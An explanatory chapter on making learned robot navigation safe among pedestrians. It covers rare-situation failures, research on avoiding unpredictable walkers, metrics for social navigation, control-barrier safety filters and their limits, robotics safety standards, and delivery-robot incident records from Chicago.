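Suppose 99% of a robot's encounters are familiar, and it fails in one in 10,000 of these. The other 1% are unusual, and it fails in one in 20 of those. The unusual encounters then cause about 83% of all failures, but a test of 70 encounters has about an even chance of including no unusual ones.

Training tends to leave failures in rare situations, because a situation that makes up 1% of practice has little influence on the average reward that the program maximises. Engineers also find and fix the frequent failures first, so the remaining ones become rarer and stranger. In an unfamiliar situation, an ordinary policy network still outputs an action, with no indication that the action may be unreliable.

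Staging the rare situations is much faster than waiting for them. In the earlier example, sudden stops happen in one in a thousand crossings, or about one in 7,000 encounters, so the robot would need more than 3,400 hours of driving to meet 300 of them. Volunteers could stage 300 in a few days. If the robot handled all of them, its failure rate in sudden stops would probably be below 1%, so they would add less than one failure per 700,000 encounters to the total. However, the team can only stage situations it has thought of, and volunteers know that the robot is coming.

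### Recognising unpredictable people

A robot could also learn to notice when a person is behaving oddly and keep further away from them. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, using SARL, the learned planner that did badly on recorded pedestrians.

They began by making the simulated people less regular. Each pedestrian has a deviation value $\rho$ and moves at every step with the velocity

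$$\mathbf{a} = (1-\rho)\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{ORCA}} + \rho\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{random}}$$

At $\rho = 0$ the person follows ORCA exactly, and at $\rho = 0.5$ half of the person's movement is random. Robots had difficulty learning among such people from the start, so training raised the maximum $\rho$ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 every 2,000 episodes.

A separate network then learned to estimate $\rho$ for each person from their recent movements. In the simulator, the program has the true value and can use it to correct the estimate. In use, the network gives high values to people who zigzag and to people who walk straight ahead without avoiding anyone.

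Finally, Pohland and colleagues made the reward depend on the estimate. The original reward penalised the robot for coming within 0.1 metres of anybody. The new one penalises it for coming within $\rho + 0.2$ metres, which is 0.2 metres for a regular walker and 0.7 metres for someone with $\rho = 0.5$.

Each stage was tested in 100 simulated scenarios with up to 20 people. The simulated people moved in a straight line or used one of two collision-avoidance methods, ORCA or CADRL, with varied settings, so the tests included behaviour absent from training.

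| Version | Trials with a collision | Collisions in total | Trials out of time | Time in people's personal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 26% | 153 | 0% | 17.0% |
| Irregular people in training | 13% | 39 | 2% | 13.5% |
| The same, with estimates of $\rho$ | 20% | 84 | 5% | 13.1% |
| The same, with the new reward | 11% | 28 | 2% | 10.8% |

Pohland and colleagues emphasise the 82% drop in the number of collisions. The share of trials with any collision fell less, from 26% to 11%, because the original robot often hit several people in one trial. Most of that fall, from 26% to 13%, came from training the robot among people who behaved irregularly. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the remaining difference between 13% and 11% could easily be chance.

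The estimates and the new reward had a clearer effect on how the robot treated people. After training with irregular people alone, it appeared over-cautious towards everyone, including those who walked predictably. The full version had the shortest average trip of the four by a small margin. In the hardest tenth of trials, it spent 31% of the time in somebody's personal space, compared with 48% for the original. Giving the robot one larger distance for everybody did not work, because it then often ran out of time.

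Collisions in 11% of trials are still far too many for a public hall. The method also needs space. In a corridor 1.8 metres wide, a robot and a person, each with a radius of 0.3 metres, can pass at most 0.6 metres apart, so the robot can't give an erratic walker 0.7 metres. Pohland and colleagues suggest that the robot could also slow down. They ran the policy on a small real robot too, where it kept further than the original SARL did from people who stood still or stopped suddenly. They didn't test it with people who zigzagged, because the robot's camera had a narrow view and its image processing was slow.

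### Measuring manners

A robot can complete thousands of encounters without a collision and still annoy the people in the hall. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goal while adjusting its behaviour so that it doesn't make things worse for those around it. The paper lists eight principles, which the table applies to the hall.

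| Principle | Something the team could measure |
|---|---|
| Safety | Contacts with people and damage to the building |
| Comfort | Time spent close to people, sudden or jerky movements |
| Legibility | How early an onlooker can tell which side the robot will pass on |
| Politeness | How often it cuts in front of somebody |
| Social competency | Share of passes on the side that local people expect |
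| Understanding others | How often it drives between people who are talking |
| Proactivity | How long it takes to resolve a standoff in a doorway |
| Suitability to the context | Whether it behaves differently in a quiet corridor and a packed hall |

Francis and colleagues treat the first seven as goals to pursue alongside the task, and use the eighth to judge how much each one matters at the time. In their example, a hospital robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, so arriving matters more than politeness. A delivery robot in the hall has no comparable urgency to justify being impolite.

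To keep people comfortable, designers often use distances from research on personal space. Francis and colleagues illustrate these with an "intimate" zone of 0.45 metres around a person and a "personal" zone of 1.2 metres, and note that the field is controversial. SA-CADRL's reward penalised only gaps under 0.2 metres, so a robot could avoid the penalty while spending much of a crossing in people's intimate zones. But the team can't make 1.2 metres a strict limit, because with one person per square metre, people stand about a metre apart and the robot would have nowhere to go.

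The delay the robot causes other people is also worth measuring directly. If the robot saves 5 seconds by pushing through a gap but delays seven people by 2 seconds each, the net loss is 9 seconds. A camera above the hall could record these delays, which the robot's log of its own travel time would miss.

Extreme caution can be inconsiderate, because a robot that always gives way can block a doorway for everyone. Francis and colleagues compare this to a crossroads where every driver waits for the others until one goes first or waves another through. Nishimura and Yonetani's *L2B* (2020) let a simulated robot take the initiative by beeping to ask people to move. Its reward included penalties for beeping at people nearby and for getting too close to them.

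| Simulated people | SARL: collided | SARL: ran out of time | With beeping: collided | With beeping: ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 3.2% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 6.4% | 15.8% | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 18.4% | 11.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% |

Beeping almost eliminated the timeouts, but with 10 or 15 people the robot collided nearly twice as often as it did without beeping. Averaged over the four crowd sizes, the collision rates with and without beeping were about the same. The simulated people were programmed to move away from the sound, whereas real students might do so in the first week and ignore it by the third. The simulation also didn't measure whether the beeping would bother people.

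Collisions, delays and distances need separate figures, because in a single score a quick trip could offset frightening a pedestrian. The team should look at the worst encounters as well as the averages. In Pohland and colleagues' tests, the improved robot spent 11% of the time in people's personal space on average, but 36% in the hardest 5% of trials.

### How a safety filter works

Engineers often write the condition that a safety filter enforces with a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive in safe situations and zero at the edge of the unsafe ones. The filter allows $h$ to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

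$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h$$

In the hall, let $d$ be the distance between the robot and a person in metres, and suppose the team wants a margin of 0.5 metres. Then $h = d - 0.5$, and the condition becomes

$$\text{closing speed} \;\le\; \alpha\,(d - 0.5)$$

The closing speed is the rate at which the gap shrinks, no matter who is moving. The constant $\alpha$ sets how late the robot may start braking. The limits below are for $\alpha = 1$ per second and a robot with a top speed of 1.2 metres per second.

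| Distance | Highest closing speed | Robot's speed towards a person who stands still | Robot's speed towards a person approaching at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 m | 2.4 m/s | 1.2 m/s (full speed) | 1.2 m/s (full speed) |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s (full speed) | 0.3 m/s |
| 1.7 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s (full speed) | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | Retreats at 0.2 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | Retreats at 0.7 m/s |
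| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | Retreats at 1.2 m/s |

If the condition holds at every moment, the robot can keep approaching the margin but never crosses it. Its distance beyond the margin never falls below $h_0 e^{-\alpha t}$, where $h_0$ is the starting value. A robot that starts 2 metres away, which is 1.5 metres beyond the margin, still has at least 0.55 metres left after one second and 0.20 metres after two.

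When the policy's action breaks the condition, the filter picks the permitted action nearest to it, a general form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes. For one person, the result is

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}} = \mathbf{v} - \max\!\big(0,\; \mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{v} + w - \alpha(d-0.5)\big)\,\mathbf{n}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the velocity that the policy outputs, $\mathbf{n}$ is the direction from the robot to the person, and $w$ is the person's speed towards the robot. The filter removes only the excess speed towards the person. Suppose the person is 2 metres away and approaching at 1.2 metres per second, and the policy outputs full speed at 45 degrees to the line between them. The robot would then move at 0.85 metres per second towards the person and 0.85 sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.3 and does not change the sideways speed, so the robot slows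 down but still moves aside.

If the policy drives the robot straight at a person, there is no sideways movement for the filter to keep. The filter then slows the robot, stops it and backs it away in a straight line. This prevents the collision, but the policy still has to know how to get past the person.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee depends on what the filter assumes about people. Suppose it assumes that each person will keep their current velocity. It then allows the robot to move at 0.5 metres per second towards somebody standing 1 metre away. The person turns round and walks towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to detect this and respond. By then the gap has shrunk by 0.51 metres to 0.49 metres, just inside the margin.

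The filter now commands the robot to retreat at more than 1.2 metres per second. If the robot can change its speed by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs at least 0.85 seconds to reach that speed, and the gap between the robot and the person would shrink by another 0.72 metres in that time. Only 0.49 metres are left, so they collide unless the person stops.

The team can allow for the robot's limited braking by choosing a smaller $\alpha$. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at $\alpha$ times the closing speed. When the robot and a pedestrian approach each other at 1.2 metres per second each, $\alpha = 1$ requires a deceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared, which is more than this robot can manage. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the required deceleration falls to 1.9, but the robot has to start slowing 3.5 metres away instead of 2.9.

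Two people can also make the conditions impossible to meet. If one approaches from the front and one from behind, both at 1.2 metres per second and both 1.5 metres away, the robot has to move away from each at 0.2 metres per second. No velocity does both, so the program needs a separate rule for such cases, usually to stop.

The team could avoid relying on people's present velocities by assuming that anybody may walk towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second at any time. The robot would then have to stay 1.7 metres from everyone. To pass a person standing in the middle of a corridor, it would need a corridor 5.2 metres wide, compared with 2.8 metres if the filter uses the person's present velocity of zero. The 4-metre corridor off the hall would be too narrow for the robot to pass, so the freezing robot problem would return, caused by the filter instead of a planner.

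No choice of $\alpha$ removes this trade-off, because the robot can't guard against every possible movement and still pass close to people. A filter could use an estimate like Pohland and colleagues' to guard against worst-case movements only from people who have already moved unpredictably, but someone who has walked steadily for ten seconds can still turn round without warning.

### Using the filter during training

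A policy that has never met the filter may keep asking for actions that the filter refuses, which makes the robot slow and hesitant. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore applied the filter during training and added a penalty for needing it. At each step:

1. The policy proposes a velocity.
2. The filter calculates the nearest permitted velocity, and the simulated robot carries it out.
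3. The program deducts points if the proposal broke the condition, and more points the further it was from the permitted velocity.
4. The policy learns from this penalty together with the ordinary reward.

Researchers tested four kinds of training on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among fixed obstacles, and ran each policy in 1,000 random layouts. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without hitting anything.

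| Training | Success with the filter in use | Success without the filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. During training, the filter had corrected dangerous actions without penalizing the policy for proposing them, so the policy didn't learn to stop. A team that trains this way can't safely remove the filter later, and the robot becomes dangerous if the filter fails.

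The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in the policy itself. With the filter turned off, policies trained with it succeeded in 92.7% of trials and policies trained without it in 91.9%, a difference that could be chance. The filter helped more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movements (91.7% versus 87.6%). The filter also prevented unsafe actions during training and made learning faster.

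Yang and colleagues want to run the finished robot without the filter because humanoids have limited computing power and noisy estimates of their own position. The team with the robot in the hall has less reason to do this, because removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, and for one person the filter is a single line of arithmetic. Noisy measurements remain a problem, but the team can allow for them with a wider margin.

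Yang and colleagues also tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid with the filter turned off. The robot steered round obstacles even when its commands would have made it hit them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, where a robot using an ordinarily trained policy caught its feet. They give no failure rate for these tests. None of the obstacles was a person, and obstacles such as columns don't change direction, so the tests don't cover the main weakness of a filter in a crowd.

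### What safety standards cover

A team that wants to put a robot in a public building also has to find out which safety standard applies. The closest one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots and sets requirements for making the design itself safe, adding protective measures, and telling users about the remaining risks.

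ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is a new edition covering service robots for personal and commercial use. It was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people, and includes more on functional safety, which is whether the parts that prevent harm, such as an emergency stop, will work when needed. It doesn't cover industrial or medical robots. According to CEN's *Robotics* (2024), an earlier draft also had no requirements for service robots in road traffic.

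Two other standards don't apply to the hall, although they sound relevant. ISO 10218-1 is for industrial robots, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes uses where the public has access. ISO 25785-1 is for mobile robots that must balance actively, on legs or wheels. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits that standard to industrial environments, and it was still a committee draft in June 2026. ISO took up the subject because its existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks didn't cover the hazards of balancing machines. For example, cutting the power stops a four-wheeled robot but makes a humanoid fall over.

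The emphasis on functional safety is a practical reason to keep the safety filter and the emergency stop separate from the learned policy. An engineer can specify exactly what a filter has to do and test whether it still does it when a sensor fails, but specifying the whole policy this way is much harder. Meeting a safety standard also wouldn't make the robot polite, because a harmless robot can still get in people's way.

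### A record from the street

Records from robots in daily use can cover far more driving than any trial, but they are useful only if they give the distance driven as well as the number of incidents. Chicago's trial of food delivery robots provides rough figures for both. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports that robots from the two companies involved, Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, drove nearly 30,000 miles on the city's pavements in 2025, and that the companies reported "just a handful" of safety incidents. In one, a man running for a bus tripped over a robot and needed stitches.

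If a handful means five, that is one incident per 6,000 miles, or about one per 190,000 crossings of a 50-metre hall. The true rate could plausibly be twice as high, because five incidents are too few for a precise estimate.

People on the pavement reported many more. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) says that a petition to pause the programme had collected more than 350 incident reports by 8 December. Over the same 30,000 miles, that would be one report per 86 miles, about 70 times the companies' rate. Neither count is neutral. The companies must declare injuries under their permits but choose what else to report. The petition attracts people who already dislike the robots, and several of them may describe the same event. Many of their complaints may also be about robots that blocked the way or came too close, which an injury count would exclude.

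The mileage figures have problems too. According to CBS News, Serve's robots routinely drove themselves but Coco's did not, so people drove some of the distance. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that people also monitor the robots and can step in. A mile of pavement usually involves far fewer encounters than a mile in the hall, where the robot would meet about 230 people at close range. Cities could ask for better figures, but Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* reports that they are still working out what data the operators should share.

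In March 2026, robots from Serve and Coco broke bus shelters within a week of each other. Coco said its robots had previously driven more than a million miles of deliveries without such a collision. For a million miles with no failures, the formula puts the upper limit on the failure rate at one per 333,000 miles, and a failure can still happen the next day. Serve responded by making its robots behave differently near bus shelters, a hand-written rule for a situation that its sensors had missed. A safety filter would not have stopped Serve's robot, because the filter requires the distance to an obstacle and the robot had not detected the glass.
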